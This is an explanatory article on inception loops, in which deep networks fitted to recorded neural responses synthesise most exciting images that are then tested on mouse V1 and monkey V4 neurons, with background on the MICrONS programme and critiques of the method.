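# Inception loops: synthesising the images that most excite a neuron and testing them in the brain

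## The search for a neuron's preferred stimulus and the MICrONS programme

An inception loop is a method for finding the images that most strongly excite individual neurons in a living animal. Researchers record the responses of many neurons to a large set of photographs, train an artificial neural network to predict those responses, and use the network to synthesise the image that should excite each neuron most. They show the animal that image and measure the same neuron's response. Walker, Sinz and colleagues introduced the method in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019), a Nature Neuroscience paper on the visual cortex of mice. They called the synthetic image a most exciting input, or MEI, and named the method after Christopher Nolan's film *Inception*.

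### What a preferred stimulus is

A visual neuron fires at different rates for different images, and one way to describe it is to find the image that makes it fire fastest. Physiologists call this image the neuron's preferred stimulus. They have characterised sensory neurons by their most effective stimuli since the recordings of Adrian and Bronk in 1928 and Hartline in 1938.

The best-known case is the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many V1 neurons in cats respond to edges at a particular orientation. Simple cells respond only when the edge falls in the right place, while complex cells still respond if it shifts slightly. The textbook preferred stimulus for both is the Gabor, a striped patch that fades towards its border.

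The simplest mathematical account of such a neuron is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

*r* = *g*(**w** · **I** + *b*)

Here **I** is the image, **w** the set of weights, *b* an offset, *g* the curve and *r* the predicted response. The weights, displayed as an image, are the neuron's linear receptive field (RF). If *g* only rises, then among images of equal contrast, the one that maximises *r* has the same pattern as **w**. The preferred stimulus therefore describes an LN neuron almost completely, leaving only the curve and the offset to measure.

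Complex cells break this equivalence. The standard account of them, the energy model, squares and adds the outputs of two Gabor filters whose stripes sit a quarter of a cycle apart:

*r* = (**w**₁ · **I**)² + (**w**₂ · **I**)²

Any blend of the two filters excites the model equally at a given contrast, and each blend is also a Gabor. A simple cell and a complex cell can therefore have the same best image but respond differently when that image is shifted slightly. Methods that return a single best image per neuron, including inception loops, cannot distinguish the two cell types from that image alone.

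Under both models, the best stimulus is a Gabor. But Walker, Sinz and colleagues point out that both models predict V1 responses to natural photographs poorly. It is therefore unclear whether the models are right about the preferred stimulus, and finding out requires a search that does not assume it is a Gabor.

### Why the search is hard

There are too many possible images to test them all. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) calculated that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^3,010 possible images if each pixel is black or white, and about 10^24,082 in greyscale. In the mouse experiments of 2019, each image was shown for half a second, followed by a pause of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so an hour of recording covers about 4,000 images.

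An experimenter can recover an LN neuron's filter by showing random noise and averaging the noise patterns that preceded spikes. Ponce and colleagues note that this averaging has produced nothing useful in higher visual areas because it cannot capture nonlinear responses. Other groups used the neuron's responses to choose the next stimulus during the recording, an idea that goes back to the 1970s. Walker and Sinz's team judged those schemes impractical because experiments yield too few responses from any one cell or limit the search to a small family of stimuli.

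Experimenters were left to choose images by hand, which Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe as a mixture of intuition, earlier findings and luck. This approach uncovered neurons that respond to faces and hands. But a neuron that fires for a cat is not necessarily a "cat neuron", and Binxu Wang of Harvard's Kempner Institute calls that inference a trap in John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*. When experimenters distorted their hand-picked images, the neurons often responded even more strongly, a sign that the original images were not the ones that excited them most.

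### Synthesis, first in artificial networks

Machine-learning researchers faced a version of the same problem with the units of artificial networks, and they had an advantage: they could read every connection weight. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned the search into an optimisation problem, which they named activation maximisation. For a unit whose activation is *h*, they looked for

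**x*** = arg max *h*(**x**), subject to ‖**x**‖ = *ρ*

that is, the input **x** that drives the unit hardest among inputs of fixed overall strength *ρ*. The constraint matters because a search could otherwise raise the activation simply by turning up the contrast. Their procedure begins with random pixels, computes the gradient (the change in pixel values that raises the activation fastest), takes a small step in that direction, rescales the image and repeats until the activation levels off.

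This kind of search can stop at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit, in networks they had trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs, and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They suggested that this pattern "could be a good first-order representation" of what a unit does. The alternative is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the unit most, but then it is hard to tell which part of each photograph caused the response. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave this as the main argument for synthesising images, because synthesis separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause.

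Nobody can compute this gradient for a biological neuron, because the weights of the circuit that feeds it are unknown. One workaround is to fit an artificial network to the neuron's responses and follow the network's gradient uphill instead. Walker, Sinz and colleagues credit earlier researchers with proposing to optimise stimuli through network models, citing work on monkey V1 from as early as 1992.

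Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, did this for 355 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. Their model was a convolutional network, which sweeps small filters across the image, applies a nonlinear step to the results and repeats the process, so that later layers respond to combinations of simpler features. They used public recordings from anaesthetised animals that were shown 270 natural images. On images held back from training, the correlation between predicted and measured firing rates averaged 0.56. Noise in the neurons limited the achievable correlation to about 0.85, and for 54 neurons the model came within 10% of its limit.

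Kindel and colleagues then adjusted random images until a model neuron reached a chosen firing rate. Of the four cells they illustrate, one yielded a spot with a contrasting surround, one a Gabor, and two yielded textures that spread across the image and matched no known type of V1 receptive field. The textures are the most interesting result but the least secure, because a network fitted to roughly 200 images per session may respond strongly to patterns that hardly affect the real neuron. The researchers worked from existing recordings and report no test of the synthetic images in an animal, so the textures could be a discovery about V1 or an artefact of the model. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg published the work in a journal two years later as *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019).

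### Two ways back to the animal

On 2 May 2019 two groups published experiments that tested synthetic images on neurons. Walker, Sinz and colleagues had posted a preprint on inception loops in 2018, and their journal paper followed later in 2019.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT worked with V4, a mid-level visual area of the monkey brain whose neurons prefer more complex features than those of V1. Like Kindel and colleagues, they used a model to synthesise images, but the MIT models start with a different kind of training. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the researchers train them on more than a million photographs, each labelled with its most prominent object. Such a network learns many visual features before anyone records a neuron, which should reduce the recording needed. However, the approach assumes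 that the neurons respond to the same features that are useful for naming objects. Walker, Sinz and colleagues avoided that assumption by training their network on the mouse recordings from the start.

The MIT group presented its result mainly as a way to control neural activity, and argued that a model can be useful for this whether or not anyone understands how it works. Controlling a neuron is less demanding than explaining what it does, because an image can excite a neuron very strongly without making it clear which of the image's features matter.

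Ponce and colleagues searched for preferred images without modelling the neuron. They used an image generator, a network that other researchers had trained on over a million photographs and that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into a colour picture. Each experiment began with 40 random textures. The monkey viewed each for a tenth of a second, and an algorithm ranked the images by the firing they evoked. The algorithm kept the ten best codes and made 30 new ones by recombining and mutating codes from the previous generation. These 40 codes produced the images for the next round. Each experiment ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would hold its gaze still.

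The experiments mostly targeted neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a later stage of the visual pathway where many neurons respond to objects and faces. Firing rose significantly during 45 of the 46 experiments. In 25 of them, the best synthetic image and the best natural one evoked significantly different responses, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in all but one of those. For one neuron, which responded best to monkey faces and torsos among 2,550 natural pictures, the method repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. The team also checked the method in V1, where the neurons' preferred stimuli were roughly known in advance. The synthetic images contained mostly the orientations that the same neurons favoured when tested with plain gratings.

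An advantage of this approach is that errors in a model of the neuron cannot mislead the search. Ponce and colleagues also report that their images drove neurons more strongly than images optimised through convolutional models of those neurons, which suggests that the models available to them were incomplete. But the approach needs a lot of recording time. A search can score up to 10,000 images, 40 in each of 250 generations, for one recording site or for the average of a group of sites. Walker, Sinz and colleagues fitted a model of more than 2,000 neurons at once to 5,000 images, each shown once, and kept another 1,000 presentations for testing it. They could then run any number of searches with no animal present. Their method requires the model to be accurate for images unlike those used to fit it, so testing the resulting images in the living neuron is an essential part of the loop.

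Repeated searches for the same IT neuron's preferred stimulus produced images that shared some features and differed in others. Ponce and colleagues were unsure whether they had found the best possible stimulus for any cell, or whether a single best one exists. They also found that the ranking of images by neural response was less stable across changes in position, size and rotation for synthetic images than for natural ones. A neuron's measured tolerance to such changes may therefore depend partly on how strongly the test image excites it.

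Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, showed that a search's success also depends heavily on the generator. They ran two searches side by side for the same recording site, one with the 2019 generator, which tends to produce texture-like patterns, and one with BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. In V1, all ten searches with the texture generator raised firing significantly, and none of the ten with BigGAN did. In V4, the texture generator succeeded in 37 of 38 searches and BigGAN in 20 of 38. In posterior IT cortex, they performed about equally well, succeeding in 67 and 65 of 106 searches respectively. A failed BigGAN search in V1 evidently does not mean that the neuron has no strongly exciting image, since the texture generator found one every time. The two networks differ in architecture and training as well as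 in the images they produce, and Wang and Ponce did not isolate which difference matters.

The posterior IT results suggest that a single exciting image can mislead about what a neuron prefers. For one site, the two searches ended with a brown curved surface and a bird-like creature on grass, and the site responded about equally to both. Anyone who saw only the second image might well have concluded that the site preferred birds. Wang and Ponce argue that such pairs share a local feature, in this case a curved edge that also appears in the bird's neck. Their measurements weakly support this. Maps of the image regions that best accounted for the responses had a median correlation of 0.13 between the two searches for the same site, and almost zero between different sites.

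### The MICrONS programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, funded part of the work on inception loops. In January 2015 it invited proposals for a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, or MICrONS. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* describes the programme as seeking to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". In practical terms, IARPA wanted software that could recognise patterns from a few examples, as human analysts do.

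Scientific American reported in *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016) that by March of that year IARPA had committed $100 million and chosen three teams with five-year plans. David Cox of Harvard, Tai Sing Lee of Carnegie Mellon and Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine led the teams. Tolias, the senior author of the 2019 inception-loop paper, worked with groups at Princeton University and the Allen Institute for Brain Science. The Allen Institute said its share was $18.7 million. The teams planned to record the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex while the animal was awake, then slice and image the same tissue finely enough to trace the connections between the neurons.

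The Baylor team recorded neural activity with calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers give the animal's neurons a protein that glows more brightly when calcium is present and watch the glow through a laser-scanning microscope. Walker, Sinz and colleagues used the two-photon version, in which a fluorescent molecule must absorb two photons of infrared light almost at once to glow. This confines the glow to a small spot below the surface. The signal is slower and less direct than an electrode's, but the method can record thousands of neurons at once, which inception loops depend on.

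*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes the finished map. It matches the activity of about 75,000 neurons to an electron-microscope reconstruction with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Walker, Sinz and colleagues acknowledge an IARPA contract for their study, along with an Amazon research award and grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, and several German public and private funders.

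It is much less clear whether the programme achieved its aim for machine learning. The mathematician David Mumford, who had supervised Lee's doctorate, told Scientific American in 2016 that he welcomed the data but was more sceptical about transferring the findings to artificial networks. IARPA's fact sheet *MICrONS* (2022) says that a "neurally informed algorithm" outperformed the state of the art in mid-2019, but does not name it.

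*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), published under the same contract as the inception-loop paper, supports a smaller claim. Li, Brendel and colleagues trained an image classifier with an added penalty that pushed its internal features to be similar for pictures that produced similar responses in a model of mouse V1. Accuracy on the noisiest test images rose from about 20% to about 50%. Using similarities computed from the raw recordings instead of the model's cleaner predictions gave no comparable gain. The classifier also became harder to fool with tiny deliberate changes to the pixels, although a purpose-built defence of the time withstood changes more than eight times larger.

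Li and colleagues said they did not know which aspect of the neural data had helped. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the V1 model's similarities between pictures correlated at 0.83 with similarities computed directly from the pixels. They replaced the neural target with a rule that uses pixels to classify pairs of pictures as alike, opposite or unrelated, and obtained about the same robustness without any recordings.

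## Building the predictive model and synthesising the images

An inception loop takes at least two days. Walker and Sinz's team recorded from each of five mice on the first day, then trained the network and synthesised the images overnight. Each model had to learn from about an hour and a half of recording.

### The recordings

The mice were awake and could run on a treadmill while their heads were held still, with a screen 15 cm from the left eye. The researchers showed them greyscale versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each. The 5,000 gave the model as much variety as possible to learn from, and the repeats let the researchers measure how much a neuron's response varies when the image stays the same.

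The microscope scanned a block of V1 that was 630 micrometres square and 50 micrometres thick, about 200 micrometres below the surface of the cortex. It covered the block in ten planes, about eight times a second, and captured more than 2,000 excitatory neurons in each mouse. Software outlined the cell bodies and estimated each neuron's activity from its calcium signal, which changes more slowly than the activity itself. The team then added up the activity between 50 and 550 ms after the image appeared to get one number per neuron per image, so the model does not capture the timing of a response. The recordings had little timing detail anyway, because only about four scans fell within each half-second showing.

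The loop also depends on finding the same neurons on another day. Before each session, the team took a detailed three-dimensional scan of the tissue, located the imaging planes within it and matched cells by position. They checked the matches by comparing responses to the 100 repeated photographs across days, and matched cells responded similarly.

### One network for thousands of neurons

A separate network for each neuron would have only 5,000 noisy numbers to learn from. Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017) explained why it helps to fit many neurons together in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*. Neurons in one visual area tend to perform similar computations at different places in the visual field. If ten neurons compute exactly the same function and the researchers know which part of the visual field each one responds to, they can pool the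 recordings to get ten times as much data.

Real neurons are less uniform, and their positions aren't known in advance, but fitting them together can still greatly reduce the data needed. In a simulation with identical linear neurons at unknown positions, regression on single neurons needed about 4,000 samples to explain 60% of the explainable variance. A convolutional model fitted to ten neurons at once needed less than a quarter of that. When data were short, the shared model was limited by how well it could find each neuron's position. Klindt and colleagues gave one version of the model the correct filter, leaving only the positions to learn, and it did barely better than a version that had learned the filter from 1,000 neurons.

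The 2019 network follows the same plan and has four parts. The core is a stack of three convolutional layers that all neurons share. It receives the photograph, shrunk to 64 by 36 pixels. The first layer sweeps filters of 15 by 15 pixels across the photograph, and the next two apply 7 by 7 filters to the output of the layer before. Each layer has 32 channels and the core passes on the output of all three, so every location has 96 features, some simple and some more complex.

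The readout turns these features into a prediction for one neuron. For neuron *i* it learns a single location (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), takes the features at that point and combines them:

*o*ᵢ = *f*( Σⱼ **w**ᵢⱼ · **v**⁽ʲ⁾(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢ )

Here **v**⁽ʲ⁾ is the feature map at spatial scale *j*, **w**ᵢⱼ are the neuron's weights for that scale, and *b*ᵢ is an offset. The function *f*(*z*) equals *z* + 1 when *z* is zero or more and e^*z* when it is negative, which keeps the prediction above zero. The scales come from repeatedly blurring the feature map, and they make the neuron's readout location easier to learn. At a coarse scale, even a badly placed readout picks up some signal from the right place, so training can move it there. Because each neuron reads from one point, the core has to build whatever spatial pattern the neuron prefers.

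The third part, the shifter, corrects for eye movements, since it is impractical to train mice to hold their gaze still. A camera filmed the pupil, and the shifter converts the pupil's position into a displacement (Δ*x*, Δ*y*) that it adds to every neuron's location. The shifter learned this conversion during training, without calibration of the camera against the screen, because correct shifts improve the predictions.

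A neuron's response to the same picture changes with arousal, so the modulator computes a positive multiplier for each neuron's output from pupil size, its rate of change and running speed. The modulator and the shifter keep running and eye movements from distorting what the core learns. Neither affects which pattern a model neuron prefers, because the multiplier scales all of that neuron's responses equally and the shifter only moves the image.

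For comparison, the team built an LN model by removing the nonlinear steps from the core. This model kept the readout, shifter and modulator, so it had the same information about the animal and could use an equally large part of the image.

### Training and the noise ceiling

The team split the 5,000 single-showing photographs at random into 4,477 for training and 523 for validation, and kept the 100 repeated ones for testing. Training minimised the Poisson loss,

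*L* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*r̂*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ log *r̂*ᵢ)

where *m* is the number of neurons, *r*ᵢ the recorded response and *r̂*ᵢ the predicted one. For each neuron the loss is lowest when the two are equal. It suits responses that vary more when they are large, as spike counts do, because it tolerates bigger errors on bigger responses. Predicting 2 when the answer is 1 adds about 0.31 to the sum, while predicting 11 when the answer is 10 adds about 0.05. The calcium responses are not spike counts, and Walker and Sinz justify the choice by its results.

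A network this flexible could also memorise the noise in its training data. The team therefore penalised rough filters in the first layer, and paused training when the correlation with the validation responses had not improved for ten passes through the data. They then returned to the best version so far and trained it with smaller steps until the correlation stalled again. For the later image search, they trained four copies of each model from different random starting weights.

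Noise in neurons' responses limits how well any model can predict them. To estimate that limit, the team showed each test photograph ten times and used the average of nine responses to predict the tenth. They call the correlation between these predictions and the actual responses the oracle correlation. They then plotted each neuron's model correlation against its oracle correlation and fitted a straight line through the origin. The slope was 0.778, so the model reached 77.8% of the oracle's performance. For this comparison, they fixed the inputs to the shifter and modulator at their averages, because the oracle predictions don't use running or eye position and a model that did could have had an unfair advantage.

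The figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the average of nine noisy responses is itself noisy and a perfect model would do better than the oracle. If the noise in a single response had four times the variance of the signal, a perfect model's correlation would be about 20% higher than the oracle's. The model therefore probably falls short of a perfect one by more than 22%. The figure also covers only photographs from the same collection as the training set, not synthetic images.

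The convolutional model predicted responses far better than the LN model in a comparison that pooled 37,379 units from the five mice. There were fewer distinct neurons than units, because the imaging planes lay only 5 micrometres apart and a single cell body often appeared in three or more of them. The software outlined the cell separately each time, and the team trained on all the outlines without merging duplicates. The statistical test treats the units as independent, which overstates its precision, but the difference between the models is too large for this to explain.

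### Why the best filter need not be the best stimulus

The LN model also provides a candidate for each neuron's preferred stimulus, its linear RF. A toy neuron shows how this candidate can fail. Suppose the neuron sees images of two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, measured relative to grey so that dark pixels are negative, and responds with

*r* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₁*x*₂

The second term adds to the response when both pixels are bright or both are dark. Allowing only images with *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1 keeps the contrast fixed.

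An experimenter shows all of these images equally often and fits a linear filter to the responses. Every image has mirror images in which one pixel changes sign, so across the whole set the product term is uncorrelated with either pixel. The best linear filter is therefore (1, 0), as if the second pixel had no effect. Showing this filter to the neuron as an image produces a response of *r* = 1.

Gradient ascent finds a better image. The gradient of *r* is (1 + 2*x*₂, 2*x*₁), which equals (1, 2) at the image (1, 0). A step of size 0.5 leads to (1.5, 1), and rescaling this to unit length gives about (0.83, 0.55). The response there is about 1.755, close to the maximum of about 1.760 at (0.81, 0.59). The best image relies heavily on the second pixel, to which the best filter gives no weight.

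The best image, (0.81, 0.59), is a worse linear filter than (1, 0) for predicting responses to the whole set, with a correlation of about 0.57 compared with 0.71. Walker and Sinz found the same pattern in their recordings, where MEIs used as filters predicted responses to the test photographs less well than the linear RFs did. An RF summarises how a neuron responds across many images, while an MEI describes only the peak, so the RF is not wrong just because the MEI excites the neuron more.

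The direction of the toy neuron's gradient depends on the image, whereas an LN model's gradient always points along its single filter and changes only in length. The team used this difference to check that their network was more than an LN model with a better-fitting output curve. They computed the network's gradients across the whole set of photographs and found that these varied along several directions.

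The toy example also shows two complications of the real search. Starting from (−1, 0), the same procedure climbs to a lower peak near (−0.54, −0.84), with a response of only about 0.37. The best pattern also depends on contrast. At a tenth of the contrast, the product term matters much less, and the best image has proportions of roughly (0.98, 0.19), again close to the linear filter. An MEI is therefore the best image at a particular contrast, and the neuron may prefer a different pattern at another.

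### The overnight search

The search adapts Erhan and colleagues' activation maximisation. For each target neuron it goes as follows:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient of the neuron's predicted response in each of the four trained networks, and average the four gradients.
3. Pass the average through a filter that weakens its fine detail.
4. Add the result to the image.
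5. Blur the image, a little less in each round.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the search converges.
7. Adjust the mean luminance and the contrast to common values.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 all guard against fine, meaningless patterns that produce a strong response. Without these steps, according to *Feature Visualization*, the image is often full of such patterns, making it a kind of optical illusion for networks.

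Averaging helps because much of this noise depends on the random weights each network started with. Patterns that excite only one of the four copies tend to cancel out, while patterns that excite all four remain. But the copies have the same architecture and learned from the same recording, so they may share errors that averaging cannot remove.

The filter in step 3 multiplies each spatial frequency in the gradient by a weight. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2018), in *Inception in visual cortex*, the preprint of the study, give it as

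*G*(*f*ₓ, *f*ᵧ) = (*f*ₓ² + *f*ᵧ²)^(−α), with α = 0.1

where *f*ₓ and *f*ᵧ are the horizontal and vertical frequencies. The journal version uses angular frequencies, ω = 2π*f*, and has an extra factor of 1/(2π)² inside the bracket, which makes the two formulas identical. The effect is mild. Doubling the frequency reduces the weight by 13%, and the finest stripes that fit across a 64-pixel image get half the weight of the broadest.

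Filtering the gradient slows the growth of fine detail without preventing it. As *Feature Visualization* explains, this changes the path of the optimisation, and sometimes which local maximum it reaches, but doesn't move the maxima. Blurring the image is a stronger intervention that penalises fine detail, suppressing genuine edges along with the noise. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes an early version with a small, constant blur after every step. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) recommends starting with a strong blur, so that the overall layout forms first, and then reducing it so that the finished image is less blurred.

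The team chose α by looking at the resulting images, so their sense of what a plausible MEI looks like influenced the method before they had tested any images on neurons. However, they used the same procedure on the LN model to produce the linear RFs, which had less fine detail than the MEIs. Smoothing suppresses fine detail, so it cannot explain the extra detail in the MEIs.

In the last step, Walker and colleagues equalised the images' brightness and contrast so that differences in either would not determine the result of the comparison. In the preprint, they set every MEI and RF to a mean pixel value of 111 and a contrast of 16, measured as the standard deviation of the pixels.

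Local peaks were a minor problem. Searches that started from different random noise produced MEIs of the same shape, as did searches using models trained on recordings of the same neurons from other days. The agreement across days is the stronger evidence, because the recording noise differed each day, but it doesn't rule out a bias from the architecture, which all the models shared.

### Choosing the neurons

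The team synthesised images for 150 neurons per mouse, chosen in several steps. They kept the more reliable half, as measured by the oracle correlation, and dropped any within 10 micrometres of the edge of the scanned area, because a small shift of the microscope could move them out of view the next day. Of the rest, they kept those in the top 30% for both the convolutional model's and the LN model's performance relative to the oracle.

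They ranked the remaining units by how far the convolutional model outperformed the LN model. To avoid choosing the same cell twice, they worked down the ranking and, for each unit they kept, removed all lower-ranked units within 20 micrometres. This left between 206 and 346 candidates per mouse, and they took the top 150 from each of the five mice, 750 in total.

Requiring a good LN prediction makes the comparison with the MEI fairer, because an RF from a model that fails to predict the neuron would be a weak baseline. But the rule also excludes ideal complex cells. Under the energy model, these cells respond identically to an image and its negative, so a linear filter fitted to a balanced set of images captures none of their response. The final ranking then favours the neurons for which the nonlinear model helped most, where the MEI was most likely to excite them more than the RF.

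## Testing the synthetic images in living brains

Over the following days, Walker and Sinz's team put the mice back under the microscope to test whether the synthetic images excited the neurons more than other images did.

### Finding the same cells again

The team matched cells between days with the three-dimensional scans described earlier. They kept five of the head mount's six adjustments locked, so they changed only the depth to return to the same tissue. They repeated the matching with several scans and kept the pairing that came up most often. The outlines of matched cells lay within 2.5 micrometres of each other in depth, much less than the height of a cell body.

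The image also had to appear in the same part of the visual field. In each session, the researchers flashed dark dots at 100 positions to find where the recorded neurons responded as a group, then centred the screen there to within about 2.5 degrees. Remaining errors in matching neurons or centring the screen would mostly have hidden a real advantage for the MEIs, since a wrongly matched neuron would not be expected to respond especially strongly to an image made for its neighbour.

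### The 2019 comparisons

Many of the MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dotted textures and curved strokes, and did not look like Gabors. The linear RFs of the same neurons were often slightly smaller, and some resembled Gabors.

In the main experiment, each mouse saw 150 MEIs and 150 linear RFs, 20 times each in random order, so every neuron was tested with the MEIs of the other 149 as well as its own. Walker and Sinz found that MEIs consistently evoked higher activity in their target neurons, and that few of the images raised any given neuron above its baseline. The second finding matters because images full of sharp detail might have excited V1 neurons in general.

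The model's predictions for the MEIs had an average correlation of 0.68 with the responses to single presentations, which is good for images so unlike the training set. But most of the MEIs barely affect a given neuron, so a model can reach much of this correlation by identifying the few that have a larger effect.

The team compared the MEI with four other images:

| Image compared with the MEI | Neurons | Stronger response to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the other image |
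|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear RF | 750 (five mice) | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 150 (one mouse) | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked photograph | 150 (one mouse) | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 150 (one mouse) | 102 | 62 | 11 |

In the comparison with linear RFs, chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 19 of the 750 neurons in each direction. Far more than that, 228, responded significantly more to the MEI, and only ten responded significantly more to the RF. The other 512 showed no significant difference. The evidence that MEIs were better for the group is very strong, but for most individual neurons the experiment did not show which image was better.

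The team found the best Gabor for each neuron by using the model to score every combination of a set of positions, sizes, orientations, stripe widths and phases. All of these Gabors had a round outline, and an elongated one might have done somewhat better, although the MEI's lead in this comparison was the clearest of the four.

For the third comparison, the team took 5,000 previously unused photographs. They masked each one to leave only the area the neuron's MEI covered, matched its brightness and contrast to the MEI's, and chose the patch with the highest predicted response. The best patches often looked very similar to the MEIs, so the features these neurons prefer occur in natural scenes.

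In the model, few of the 5,000 photographic patches excited a neuron nearly as much as its MEI. On average, 1.6% of them (about 80) produced more than half of the response predicted for the MEI, and 0.04% (about two) produced more than three quarters.

Eleven neurons responded significantly more to the masked photograph than to the MEI, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Some of them probably preferred the photograph, which would mean the model had not found their best image. The fourth comparison used the unmasked version of the same photograph. The team had not chosen it as the best full-size photograph, so the result does not show that MEIs beat every photograph a mouse might see.

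### Why the MEI is not simply a better filter

The MEIs might have done better than the LN model's images only because the LN model estimated each neuron's filter badly and the MEI was a cleaner estimate of the same filter. Walker and Sinz checked this in two ways.

The first was the comparison described earlier, in which MEIs used as linear filters predicted responses to photographs less well than the RFs did. An MEI can include features that excite the neuron only in combination. A linear filter weights each feature separately, so it makes errors on photographs that contain only some of them.

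In the second check, they fitted an LN model to the convolutional network's predictions instead of the recorded responses. The resulting RFs looked virtually identical to the originals. The network had therefore captured the same linear part of each neuron's behaviour as the LN model, and the differences between MEIs and RFs came from the nonlinear part.

The results also count against the energy model of complex cells. The images that best excite an energy-model neuron are all Gabors, so the best Gabor should have done as well as the MEI. For 93 of 150 neurons, it did significantly worse. Walker and Sinz argue that the comparison with linear RFs also tests energy models, because under those models the RF and the MEI should be identical. That argument is weaker, since an ideal energy-model neuron has no linear RF to compare, and the selection rules excluded such neurons. The Gabor comparison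 shows that many of the selected neurons do not follow the energy model, but not how many other V1 neurons follow it.

The selection also favoured neurons that the nonlinear model predicted much better, so 569 out of 750 is not an estimate for V1 as a whole. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later reported a check on randomly chosen neurons. Three of the four comparisons also come from a single mouse, with one recording session per comparison. The Gabor result would have been more convincing if it had been repeated in a second animal.

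The images were all static, so the experiment did not test which movement a neuron prefers. The team also ran the loop only once. They did not use the responses to the MEIs to improve the model, or show images that differed slightly from each MEI, which they suggest as a next step. The experiment shows that MEIs excite these neurons more than several strong alternatives do, but not that each MEI is the image that excites its neuron most.

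### Single neurons in monkey V4

Mouse V1 was a demanding test of the method because physiologists already had a detailed account of what V1 neurons prefer. The method may be more useful in areas where they lack one. The MIT group had already driven activity in monkey V4 with synthetic images, but its electrodes picked up several neurons at once, so a complex image might have combined the simpler preferences of several neurons.

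In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2023) separated the signals of individual cells. They lowered a probe with 32 contacts through nearly the full 2 mm depth of the cortex and recorded more than 1,200 neurons over 100 sessions with two macaques. The monkeys kept their eyes on a spot while greyscale photographs appeared for 120 ms each.

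The V4 model differs from the 2019 model in its core, which is a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that other researchers had already trained to classify photographs. Willeke and colleagues kept the core's weights fixed and trained only the mapping from one of its intermediate layers to each neuron's response. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' mean responses to new photographs.

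This kind of probe cannot record from the same neurons on another day, so the team ran the whole loop in one session. They showed about 9,000 photographs, trained the models in minutes, chose the six neurons that the models predicted best and synthesised their MEIs while the recording continued. For each neuron, they also picked the seven most exciting patches from 5,000 other photographs, matched to the MEI in size, position and contrast.

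To confirm that they still had the same cell, the researchers compared the shapes of its electrical spikes and its responses to 75 repeated photographs before and after. Of 82 neurons that passed the first check, 27 failed the second, leaving 55 neurons from one monkey. These neurons responded more strongly on average to their MEIs than to the matched patches. The model predicted responses to the synthetic images and patches as accurately as responses to ordinary photographs, with a correlation of 0.61 for both. The 55 neurons are among the best-modelled of the 1,200, so they are a favourable sample.

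The MEIs included patterns like fur, grids, curved edges and eyes, and neurons along the same probe tended to have similar MEIs. The team showed 25 lab members two sets of nine MEIs, one from a single session and one from a mixture of other sessions, and asked which set's images looked more alike. On average, the lab members picked the single-session set for 73% of the sessions, where chance was 50%. Willeke and colleagues take this as evidence that V4, like V1, may group neurons with similar preferences into vertical columns. They acknowledge that other recent recordings found scattered clusters instead.

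eLife published the study in 2026 as a reviewed preprint, together with two anonymous reviews. Both reviewers of the Willeke preprint objected that the team had tested no core other than ResNet-50. The MEIs might then reflect the network's architecture and the photographs it learned from, as well as the neurons. The team had also pointed out that its MEIs fall into groups resembling the features of artificial networks, and the first reviewer called this reasoning possibly "a bit circular". The second asked whether ResNet was "just re-stating what it already knows". eLife lists the preprint as not revised, and this version includes no reply from the researchers.

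The test in the monkey answers part of this objection, because images that only reflected the network's biases should not have excited the neurons more than carefully matched photographs did. But if many images excite a neuron strongly, the network may still influence which ones the search finds. The similarity to artificial networks is therefore the study's least certain finding.

The objection applies less to the similarity along a probe, because the same core produced the MEIs for every session and its biases should have affected all of them. The second reviewer worried instead that the electrical connections shared by contacts on one probe could make the recorded neurons appear more alike than they are. The reviewer asked for an analysis of correlations in the raw responses before any model fitting, which seems like the right way to check.

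### Whether accurate models use the right features

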